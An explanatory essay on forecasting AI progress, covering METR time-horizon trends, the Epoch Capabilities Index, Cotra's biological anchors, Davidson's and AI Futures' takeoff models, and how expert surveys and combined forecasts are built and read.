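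Twenty months later, the trend looks too slow. If the METR time horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have been about seven hours by November 2026. That month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months and time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models.

These numbers do not fit a single curve. Doubling every 3.6 months from one hour in March 2025 gives 47 hours, while growth from one hour to 27 over the same period implies a doubling every 4.2 months. The mismatch is possible because METR had changed the tasks. It had little choice, since AI systems were succeeding at nearly all the old ones, and a test that a system almost never fails cannot measure how much the system has improved.

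Changing the set of tasks can also change the estimate of past progress. When METR (2026) released an enlarged set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although both figures covered much the same period. Over twenty months, a one-hour time horizon would grow to 13 hours at the older rate and 25 hours at the newer one. Long tasks are also expensive to time, so only 5 of the 31 long tasks in the enlarged set had times from people who had completed them, and METR estimated the rest.

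By February, a progress report from METR (2026) described even this set as nearly saturated. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that this resulted in an interval of 5 to 66 hours for one model, and warns that part of the apparent speed-up could be a statistical artefact. Other modelling choices matter less. METR (2026) estimated in a March note that capping tasks at eight hours would lower the 50% figures by only 10–15%.

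The November tasks are harder and much longer, so the 27-hour figure is more credible than an extrapolation from the old set would be. But the comparison with March 2025 supports only the loose conclusion that, on tasks with checkable answers, AI has improved considerably faster than one doubling every seven months.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Computers can mark most of METR's tasks automatically, and developers can train AI on that kind of problem. The November update also included tasks that need judgement, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

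AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate was much higher for monitoring training runs (79%) than for writing the code that serves models to users (25%).

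*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 essay, uses such data as its main evidence against extrapolating from benchmarks. It calculates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks that take people about sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that estimates based on METR's measure are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap arises because METR timed good general programmers, and a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times as fast.

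A constant gap would delay real work by only about a year and a half, since a factor of 33 is about five doublings at 3.6 months each. The essay's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, and OpenAI's percentages partly support it. Assuming that each band of tasks can be represented by its middle length and that success falls with length as in METR's model, the task length for 50% success at OpenAI rose from about 50 minutes in March to just over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The length for 80% success rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. Four percentages are thin evidence, and the 80% figures lie outside the range they cover, but they suggest that AI's ability to do longer tasks is improving much faster than its reliability on short ones. The 50% figure is more relevant to concerns about what AI could occasionally achieve, while the 80% figure is more relevant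 to whether companies will replace their staff.

### A second measure and a change of slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. It can therefore compare models tested on different benchmarks, and new benchmarks can replace saturated ones without interrupting the series. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

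Epoch AI finds that the best score on the index rose by 6 points a year among models without step-by-step reasoning, and by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The older trend fitted its own period well but gave no sign of this acceleration. Extended to November 2026, it gives a score of about 146, which AI had already reached in April 2025.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well different curves would have predicted such changes. It fitted eight curves to the early data for four measures and compared their predictions with later results, mainly over the next six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. For three measures, including the index and the METR time horizon, two straight lines described the data best, with a jump and a steeper slope when reasoning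 models arrived. But several curves that keep accelerating did about as well on individual measures, and the curves' forecasts differ enormously over ten years even though they differ little over six months.

The fourth measure, based on machine-learning problems that models must solve in five attempts without outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI notes that the other three lean towards mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically. So the steeper slope may reflect progress on the tasks developers have trained AI to do more than progress in AI generally.

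How a trend looks also depends on when someone checks it. Epoch AI fitted its line to record-setting models up to June 2026. By mid-August the line had risen to 164.5, but no newer model in Epoch AI's data had beaten June's best score of 162.5, so an observer could have called this a slowdown. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which Epoch AI scored at 174, the top of the line's 90% range for that week (164 to 174). The same observer might then have called it an acceleration. Epoch AI had also switched the index to a new statistical method on 4 November, so the score and the earlier line may not be strictly comparable.

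### Choosing a trend after seeing the data

A forecaster has to choose which period of past data to extrapolate, and that choice can determine the forecast. In March 2025, METR's full record showed AI task length doubling every seven months, but Infobae put the doubling time in 2024 alone at three months. Extrapolating the full record gave about seven hours for November 2026, while extrapolating 2024 alone gave about 100 hours. The reported figure was 27 hours. An intermediate rate chosen in hindsight would match that figure, but the match doesn't show how well the rate will predict later results.

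The latest argument of this sort concerns Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the company's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, dprkay (2026) found that the same chart also fit well with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. That slope is within METR's interval, so the two analyses agree that progress sped up, but they differ on how much of the rise was a single jump that may not happen again.

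As with reference classes, it is safest to choose the measure, the starting date and the shape of the curve before seeing how well they fit, and to report results for several choices. Farmer and Lafond's formula can give a minimum margin of error. In their data, *K* averaged about 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. If the METR time horizon followed this pattern, with seven yearly changes to estimate from and θ at 0.63, a ten-year forecast would have a standard error equal to about five years of progress, whether the doubling time was 7 or 3.6 months. None of the 53 technologies improved nearly as fast, so the true margin could be much wider.

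### When growth runs out

A steady trend usually depends on something else that is growing, and it can slow when that growth ends. Suppose a technology follows Wright's law and its annual production has been rising by 41% a year, so that cumulative production doubles every two years. If annual production then levels off, the next doubling takes about three and a half years, the one after it seven, and the one after that fourteen. Costs that had been falling by 11% a year soon fall by 3% or less, even though Wright's law still holds exactly. A forecaster using Moore's law would have no warning of the slowdown.

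AI trends depend on growing spending, better chips and better algorithms. The trend curve doesn't show how long these can continue, so a forecast that runs for decades needs to address that separately.

### From a curve to a date

Even a perfect extrapolation of the METR time horizon would not be enough to predict when AI will transform society. A forecaster also needs a separate estimate of the time horizon at which laboratories would run themselves or people would lose control. The table starts from a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 and shows when AI would reach three possible thresholds.

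| Length of task | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | October 2028 | July 2030 |
| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | May 2030 | August 2033 |

The longest threshold, a career of work, is almost 500 times the shortest, a month, yet at the faster rate AI would reach them less than three years apart. While growth is this quick, people who disagree strongly about how capable AI must be should still expect similar dates. If growth slowed to one doubling every three years, the gap would widen to about 27 years and their dates would spread out again.

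The index has the same problem, though less obviously, because its points have no meaning outside the scale. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the METR measure at 80% success. At 14 points a year, that means a doubling about every four months, which agrees fairly well with METR's own rate. But the rule only converts one benchmark score into another. Neither scale captures much of the judgement that systems lacked in METR's November tests, such as knowing which experiment is worth running. A forecaster who thinks this judgement is what present systems need to become transformative would need a trend in judgement, which nobody has yet measured for long enough to extrapolate.

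## Modelling the inputs to AI progress

Some forecasters model the money, chips and research behind AI progress to judge how long it can continue. They estimate how much computation developers would need to train transformative AI and how fast the available computation is growing, then use these estimates to project the year in which developers will have enough.

They count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Better algorithms matter too, because a developer who gets the same result from half the computation gains as much as one who doubles the number of chips. Effective compute combines the two. It is the computation used to train a system multiplied by the gain in the efficiency of algorithms since some base year. If transformative AI needs *G* times the effective compute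 of today's largest system, and effective compute grows *g*-fold each year, then

waiting time in years = log *G* / log *g*

Nearly all the disagreement is about the size of *G* and *g*, and whether *g* will stay constant.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 nobody knew how much computation transformative AI would need, so Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy looked for comparisons in biology, where evolution had already produced intelligence. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses six of these comparisons, or anchors, and gives each a weight.

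| Anchor | Computation needed to train transformative AI | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About what a human brain performs while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium | The same network with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long | The same network with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
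| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems have performed over evolutionary history | 10% |

As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, she kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

The three neural-network anchors carry most of the weight, and Cotra calculated them with one formula:

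training computation = *F* × *H* × *KP*ᵅ

*F* is the computation the system performs per second of its own experience. Cotra's central value was 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the human brain, to allow for less efficient engineering. *P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. She put it at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. *KP*ᵅ is the number of learning examples a network of that size needs, with *K* and α taken from experiments on smaller networks. *H* is how many seconds of experience it takes to determine whether a change has made the system better or worse. Cotra calls this the effective horizon length, which is different from the METR time horizon.

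With *H* at one second, the total is about 10³¹ FLOP. A year is about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a system that had to wait a year for each piece of feedback would need more than 10³⁸. Cotra called *H* her biggest source of uncertainty. A program that answers customer-service calls gets useful feedback on almost every word, so its *H* is short, even though a call lasts several minutes. Running a company for decades might require abilities that can be learned only from long experience. She expected that networks trained with quick feedback could do or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work, and pointed to the programming assistants then coming onto the market. AI's progress in programming since then has supported her view.

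CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives medians of 10²⁸ FLOP for the lifetime anchor and 10³², 10³⁴ and 10³⁷ for the three neural-network anchors. Cotra combined all six anchors into one distribution and lowered the probability of the smallest values. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, she said the result spanned about 22 orders of magnitude.

She then estimated what developers could afford:

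- **Spending.** The largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and the sum would then double every two to two and a half years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She took the ceiling from past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. If a country spends 1% of its GDP for five years, and the whole project costs five times as much as the final training run, that run can cost 1% of one year's GDP.
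- **Price of computation.** The price would halve every two and a half years, down to a fixed floor.
- **Algorithmic progress.** The computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years, which means that efficiency would grow by about 26–41% a year.

The chance of transformative AI by a given year is then the share of the requirement distribution that lies within the compute developers can afford by that year. If they can afford the equivalent of 10³³ FLOP with 2020 algorithms in 2040, and 35% of the distribution lies below that, the chance is 35%. According to Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra rounded her own median to 2050.

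### How the inputs turned out

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, credits Cotra with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly because developers used far more computation, which many people found hard to believe at the time. He also thinks she was close on spending and the price of chips. She expected a billion-dollar training run by 2025. In a reply to a reader, Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4.5, released that year, cost $400 million to train. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament expected the most expensive run by 2025 to cost only $35 million.

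Cotra's largest error was in algorithmic progress, where she assumed that efficiency would grow roughly 30% a year and Epoch AI later found that it had tripled each year. Her main evidence was a study in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained image-recognition programs released between 2012 and 2019. The computation needed to match AlexNet, the best program of 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because researchers can optimize directly for a simple benchmark but not for a system that nobody has built. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on this input and had spent less time on it than on any other.

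Her caution made the error worse but did not cause most of it. A halving every 16 months means growth of 68% a year, still far below the 200% that Epoch AI measured. Alexander suggests the rates differ because AlexNet's task had become easy, so researchers had already found most of the savings, while much remained to discover at the frontier.

The most detailed comparison of forecast and outcome is John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). It found that Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model forecast that effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold a year, against about 12-fold in Epoch AI's data. Alexander gives 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold instead. He also uses 3.6 for the measured yearly growth in physical computation, a different quantity, so his figures need careful reading. The table shows how long it would take at each rate to go from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to 10³⁵, an increase of twelve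 orders of magnitude.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Where the figure comes from | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Davidson's assumptions, according to Crox | 30 |
| 3.6-fold | Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions, according to Alexander | 22 |
| 10.7-fold | Epoch AI's data, according to Alexander | 12 |
| 12-fold | Epoch AI's data, according to Crox | 11 |

On Alexander's figures, a forecast made in 2020 moves from about 2042 to 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 partly because she assumed rates for the years after 2025 that multiply to growth of only about 2.2 to 2.6 times a year.

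Crox's numbers are also evidence that underestimating algorithmic progress was not the only source of error. The settings he lists for Davidson's model imply that physical computation would roughly double each year and that software would improve by about 25%. The measured annual increases were four- to fivefold for computation and threefold for software. Each therefore grew at least twice as fast as Davidson had assumed, and they contributed about equally to his error. Alexander's claim that one parameter caused nearly all the error fits Cotra's report better than Davidson's.

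The measured figure for algorithmic progress is uncertain. Crox notes that Epoch AI had few data points and could not fully separate better algorithms from better training data. Some improvements help only large systems, so a single efficiency multiplier is misleading.

All of this evidence concerns *g*, since nobody can check *G* until somebody builds transformative AI. METR's results are weak evidence about which neural-network anchor is right, although Alexander argues that they already rule out the shortest one because AI now finishes tasks that take people hours. METR measures how long a task takes people, while Cotra's *H* measures how long the system waits for feedback during training. A system trained on quick feedback may still learn to do long tasks.

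### When AI does the research

In Cotra's model, AI's capabilities don't affect how fast algorithms and chips improve. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) drops that assumption. Davidson divides human work into tasks and asks how much effective compute an AI system needs to readily perform a given share of them. His best guess was that a system able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. Between those points, AI does a growing share of the research that improves chips and algorithms, and investors spend more as AI becomes more useful. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* presents the result as an economic growth model that combines Cotra's framework with earlier models of automation. Alexander reports that Davidson's model moved the median date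 for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

The most important part is the feedback from software to research. Let *S* be the efficiency of AI software and *R* the total research effort so far, and suppose that

*S* = *R*ʳ

The exponent *r* is the return to research. Davidson used 1.25, so each doubling of effort produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Crox kept that value and found it consistent with efficiency tripling each year if research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4 to the power 1.25 is about 3.

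Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research, so the effort added each year is proportional to *S*:

yearly addition to *R* = *c* × *S* = *c* × *R*ʳ

Dividing by *R* gives a growth rate of *c* × *R*ʳ⁻¹. If *r* is greater than 1, this rate rises as research accumulates, so progress accelerates. If *r* equals 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is less than 1, progress slows because new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

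Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the previous one. At *r* = 1.25 the ratio is 0.87, so if the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) take less than six years. At *r* = 0.8 the ratio is 1.19, and ten doublings take almost 25 years. A fairly small change in *r*, which nobody has measured well, therefore determines whether progress explodes or gradually slows.

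Acceleration is harder to reach because researchers need chips for experiments as well as for running AI workers. If each doubling of the AI workforce produces only *a* doublings of useful research, with *a* below 1, acceleration requires *r* × *a* > 1. With *r* at 1.25, *a* must be above 0.8, so even a moderate shortage of chips for experiments could prevent an explosion.

Partial automation also has a limited effect on the speed of research. If AI instantly does half the work in a research project, the project can finish at most twice as fast, and at 90% the limit is ten times as fast. In Crox's updated run of Davidson's model, the pace of progress barely changes until AI performs more than 80% of AI research. Effective compute then grows by about ten orders of magnitude in two years. Crox warns that the model applies each new algorithm immediately, with no delay for training the next system,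 which probably exaggerates that speed.

### The AI Futures Model

By 2025, forecasters could measure what AI systems did at each level of effective compute, which gave them an alternative to the human brain as a guide to how much more compute AI would need. The AI Futures Project based its model on these measurements. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a December 2025 post by Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes three stages.

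The first stage ends with the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all the programmers at a leading developer. The model relates the METR time horizon to effective compute and extends this relationship to estimate when the horizon will reach a length that the forecaster considers sufficient. Unlike a simple extrapolation, it allows for growth in computation and staff to slow down, for AI to speed up the research that produces its successors, and for each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last. The reason for the last change is that an AI able to beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

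In the middle stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends when an AI has as much taste as the best human researcher and no longer needs people. Its length depends on how good AI's taste is when coding becomes automated, how quickly that taste improves, and how much a shortage of compute for experiments slows research.

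The last stage runs from automated research to superintelligence. AI Futures asks whether improvements in taste alone, without more chips or better coding, would make each doubling of research speed quicker than the one before. Three estimates decide the answer:

- how much more a top researcher gets out of an experiment than a median one
- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows
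- how quickly new ideas become harder to find

With Lifland's median values, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last, so taste alone does not cause an explosion. But each doubling is faster than the last in 38% of the simulations, and takes at most 0.7 times as long in 17%. In a model where growing computation also helps, AI can still reach superintelligence quickly when taste alone would not be enough.

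The model rests on less data than the diagrams suggest. METR's tasks support the first stage, and records of how fast AI has moved through the human range on various measures inform the estimate of research taste. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that only some of the parameters are based on data and the others are intuitive guesses. Kokotajlo trusts the model less on the speed of the final stage than on dates, and is nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend.

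AI Futures corrected the model's published results in January 2026, which made the forecast dates slightly later and the final stage slightly slower. It has also restated the main milestone, the Automated Coder. In the December version, an Automated Coder working alone with at most 5% of a developer's computation had to be as productive as that developer's human programmers without AI. The first update of 2026 replaced this with the test discussed earlier, a company's choice between its engineers and its AI.

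### Objections and replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued that comparisons with the brain are of little use for predicting when AI will arrive, because they do not show how computation becomes intelligence. He expected new methods that no multiplier for algorithmic progress could capture. He gave the example of aeroplanes, which an engineer could not have built with any amount of 1900 technology but which were common by 1920. He also argued that AI would arrive earlier than Cotra's date, because if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

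Karnofsky argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions the report did not make. Cotra had considered breakthroughs as well as steady gains. Six years on, Alexander finds no change of method as large as the one Yudkowsky seemed to predict, though he counts the reasoning models of 2024 as a real change of slope. Yudkowsky was apparently right about the direction of the report's error but not, so far, about its cause. His argument still matters for anyone who expects present methods to stall.

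The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's elaborate report added little to its assumption that computation would keep getting cheaper. If it does, developers can eventually afford almost any amount of it. Alexander replies that every forecast assumes some background conditions, and that working out their consequences is still useful. Nostalgebraist also mentioned, almost in passing, that the estimate of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper about image classifiers. This turned out to be the more serious weakness. The six anchors attracted most of the attention, but Alexander reports that keeping only the anchor that assumes a brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days would barely change the forecast.

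Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, noted that Cotra gave the requirement an enormous range but used single values for how fast chips and algorithms improved. Her forecast therefore looked cautious but left out the uncertainty that mattered most, and it put the chance of transformative AI by many forecasters' current median dates below 10%. Hobbhahn also correctly expected algorithms to improve faster than she had assumed, although he had two more years of data.

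Some readers suspect that modellers adjust their inputs until the forecast date seems respectable. Cotra had little room to do this with algorithmic progress, because hardly any other studies existed. Her 2022 revision is harder to defend against this suspicion, since she moved her median by ten years and attributed the change mostly to further thought and discussion rather than new events. Outsiders cannot rule out such adjustments, but modellers can limit them by publishing their input ranges before they run the model.

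The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised the model behind *AI 2027* in detail. One version made each doubling of the METR time horizon take 10% less time than the last, so the horizon becomes infinite after ten times the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, this happens in less than four years, whether the horizon starts at one second or one day. Much of the result therefore came from the choice of curve rather than from measurements of current systems.

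Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to make changes. He defended publishing the model because it exposed the team's reasoning so that critics could correct it, and he still thought that faster-than-exponential growth was plausible. His argument that the METR time horizon must eventually become infinite is reasonable, but it does not show that growth is already faster than exponential or that 10% is the right rate.

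The December 2025 model supports part of the criticism. It predicted a superhuman coder about five years later than the earlier model did. AI Futures attributes about two of those years to having overestimated how much AI would speed up research before then. The earlier model left out diminishing returns to software research and contained a bug. Slower growth in computation and staff, the need for computation in experiments, and new parameter estimates added about a year each. Errors in the earlier model's logic mattered at least as much as any single estimate, and varying the parameters would not have revealed them.

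Karnofsky offers a more modest defence of the approach in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the specific weaknesses critics have raised, but thinks the method can still narrow the range of plausible dates. So far it has limited the latest plausible date better than the earliest. If as much computation as evolution used would be enough, transformative AI is unlikely to arrive much later than the year developers can afford that amount, provided they can find a workable method. No comparable argument sets an earliest date, because algorithms may need far less computation than evolution used. Planners who read the 10% chance by 2031 as a firm lower limit were therefore relying on the less well-supported end of the range.

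### Running a sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs a forecast depends on. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* is a simple place to start, because anyone can change the settings of Davidson's model and see how the forecast dates change. Crox raised the model's growth of AI inputs to match Epoch AI's data. He also cut the effective compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, on the grounds that the systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks.

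| Change to the model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in inputs | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The separate effects add up to more than thirteen years, but together the changes save only about eleven and a half, because each factor of ten removed from the requirement saves less time when effective compute grows faster. The 2.5% figure is a judgement that Crox admits is hard to support with data, yet it moves the date further than the growth rates do. The growth rates are also uncertain, but they rest on more evidence.

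Suppose that in 2020 transformative AI needs 10¹² times the effective compute of GPT-3, and that spending grows 2.1-fold a year, computation per dollar 1.32-fold and algorithmic efficiency 1.3-fold. Effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the product of these rates, and reaches the required level in about 22 years. A forecaster can then choose a low and a high value for each input and change one at a time to see how much it affects the wait.

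| Input | Low to high value | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute needed, relative to GPT-3 | 10⁹ to 10¹⁵ | 16 to 27 years |
| Yearly growth in spending | 1.5 to 2.5 | 29 to 19 years |
| Yearly growth in computation per dollar | 1.2 to 1.5 | 23 to 20 years |
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 1.26 to 1.9 | 22 to 17 years |

The range for algorithms comes from the evidence Cotra had, in which the computation or time needed for a task halved every 13 to 36 months. With this range, algorithms are only the third most important input. Epoch AI later measured algorithmic efficiency tripling each year, a rate that lies well outside the range and would have cut the wait to 13 years. Alexander suggests that a formal analysis might have identified algorithms as crucial, but it would have done so only if the forecaster had widened the range beyond the published studies. Thin evidence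 is a good reason to widen it. Experts can help if they see the ranges before the results and say which values would surprise them.

Changing one input at a time also hides the effect of several being wrong together. In this example, the wait is 11 years if every input takes its most favourable value and 42 if every input takes its least favourable. Neither extreme is likely if the inputs are independent. But an investment boom would raise spending and attract the researchers who improve algorithms, so fast values tend to occur together. The usual solution is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for every input from its distribution, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times. Related inputs are drawn so that they tend to rise and fall together. The forecaster can then read off the probability for whatever year a plan depends on. Each input's effect on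 that probability is worth checking as well as its effect on the median, because an input that hardly affects the median may double the chance of a very early date.

The equations also need testing, because varying only the numbers in them doesn't show how much a forecast depends on the shape of the curve. When Kokotajlo replaced his faster-than-exponential curve for the METR time horizon with an ordinary exponential and kept everything else fixed, the forecast arrival of an Automated Coder moved back five years. When he also used the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models, the delay shrank to one year.

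Even a thorough analysis doesn't account for mistakes that nobody has noticed, so Lifland adjusts for them after running the model. In December 2025 he moved his median date for the Automated Coder about a year and a half later, mainly because of unknown errors and possible shortages of training data. He also moved the date by which he was 90% confident it would arrive from 2062 to 2085. The size of such an adjustment depends on judgement, so a forecaster should publish the model's original result beside the adjusted one.

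## Asking experts and skilled forecasters

Models of the inputs to AI progress rely on human judgement for many of their numbers, such as the weights on Cotra's anchors and Lifland's allowance for unknown errors. A planner can also skip the model and ask people for a forecast directly. This is quick, works where no trend exists, and draws on knowledge that nobody has put into a model. But the answer can change by decades depending on whom the planner asks, how the question is worded, how the replies are combined, and whether respondents see one another's replies before answering.

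### Whom to ask

Few AI experts have practised forecasting, and most people with excellent forecasting records have never built an AI system. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, looking for signs that knowing about AI helps people predict its arrival. More than a third of the predictions named a date 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, and sceptics then cited this as evidence that AI researchers have no special knowledge of the date.

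AI Impacts later checked the same data and traced that conclusion to a misread spreadsheet column. Armstrong and Sotala thought the column identified experts, but it recorded the kind of argument behind each prediction, with "expert authority" as one option. An AI researcher who had argued from a model therefore counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When AI Impacts sorted the predictors by occupation, people who worked specifically on general AI expected it earlier than other AI researchers did.

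Their study also found that predictions that had already failed were similar to current ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because only predictions with short horizons could have failed already. A prediction made in 1970, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if its predicted date was before 2012.

The choice of sample matters because people who expect general AI soon are more likely to choose a career in it. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at two large AI conferences and a smaller one devoted to human-level AI. Those at the smaller conference gave earlier dates and narrower ranges. The paper also reviews older surveys with the same pattern. In 2012, Müller and Bostrom collected 170 responses, over 40% of them from groups interested in general AI, and got a median of 2040. Walsh later got medians of 2065 and 2061 from two groups of AI researchers, and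 2039 from people who had read an online article about a poker-playing program.

Experts' forecasts of AI progress seem to depend little on their occupation. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, compared forecasts from computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

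### Two wordings, decades apart

Katja Grace and her colleagues have run the largest surveys of AI researchers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists rounds in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2016 round had 352 respondents and the 2023 round had 2,778, all of whom had recently published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals.

Each round included two questions about the end point of automation. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be possible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not employers adopted the machines. The table gives the year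 by which the combined forecast reached 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore never be later than the date for tasks. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual respondent was inconsistent, but the group's answers cannot both be right. One possible reason is that the occupation question came after others about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and about a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about such a job may give a later date than someone asked about tasks in general.

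The date for tasks moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and its successors appeared. That shift got a lot of attention, but the question's wording made more than five times as much difference in the same survey. A planner who quotes 2047 without the other figure is therefore letting the choice of question determine the answer.

The surveys also asked about timing in two ways. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%, and the rest gave the chance for fixed numbers of years. People given fixed years tended to expect AI later, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that it was unclear which version was more accurate. Surveys can address this by giving each wording to a random part of the sample and publishing both results, as Grace's team did.

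AI has already reached some of the nearer milestones. In 2023 the respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch and could fine-tune a language model without help. AI agents could do both by late 2026. This is little evidence about the dates for complete automation, which depend on the hardest tasks.

### Combining the answers

Suppose five forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2100, and answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Their mean is 13.6% and their median is 5%. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds:

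1. Turn each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). This gives 1/99, 1/49, 1/19, 1/9 and 1.
2. Multiply them. The product is 1/829,521.
3. Take the fifth root, because there are five forecasters. The result is about 1/15.3.
4. Turn the odds back into a probability: 1/(1 + 15.3), or 6.1%.

The methods react very differently when one person changes their mind.

| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
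|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 13.6% | 5% | 6.1% |
| Lowest answer falls from 1% to 0.01% | 13.4% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Highest answer rises from 50% to 99% | 23.4% | 5% | 14.1% |

The mean of a group's risk estimates depends largely on the highest one and barely changes when someone lowers a small estimate to a tiny one. The median doesn't change when an extreme estimate becomes more extreme, which is useful if the change was a typing error and harmful if it was informed. The geometric mean of odds changes with estimates at both ends, so it suits forecasters who can really tell 1% from 0.01%. Few people have shown that they can, and a single answer of 0% makes the result zero.

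If a planner thinks that one of the five forecasters is right but has no idea which, the mean of their answers is the correct probability to act on. For rare catastrophes, the method of combining forecasts can matter more than the choice of forecasters, so anyone who publishes a combined figure should also publish the individual answers.

Averaging also improves accuracy, for a reason that simple algebra shows. For any set of forecasts on one question,

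Brier score of the mean = average individual Brier score − variance of the forecasts

If no catastrophe happens, the five forecasters score 0.053 on average. The variance of their answers is 0.034, so their mean forecast scores 0.019. The mean forecast can never score worse than the forecasters do on average, and it improves on them most when they disagree most. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that everyone shares. If all five had said 5% and the catastrophe happened, their mean forecast would have been as wrong as each of theirs.

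Adding weaker forecasters can also make a combined forecast less accurate. In a tournament for automated forecasters that Metaculus ran in early 2026, combining the forecasts of between two and ten of the best programs beat the top program alone, but the combined forecast got worse as the number of programs grew towards fifty.

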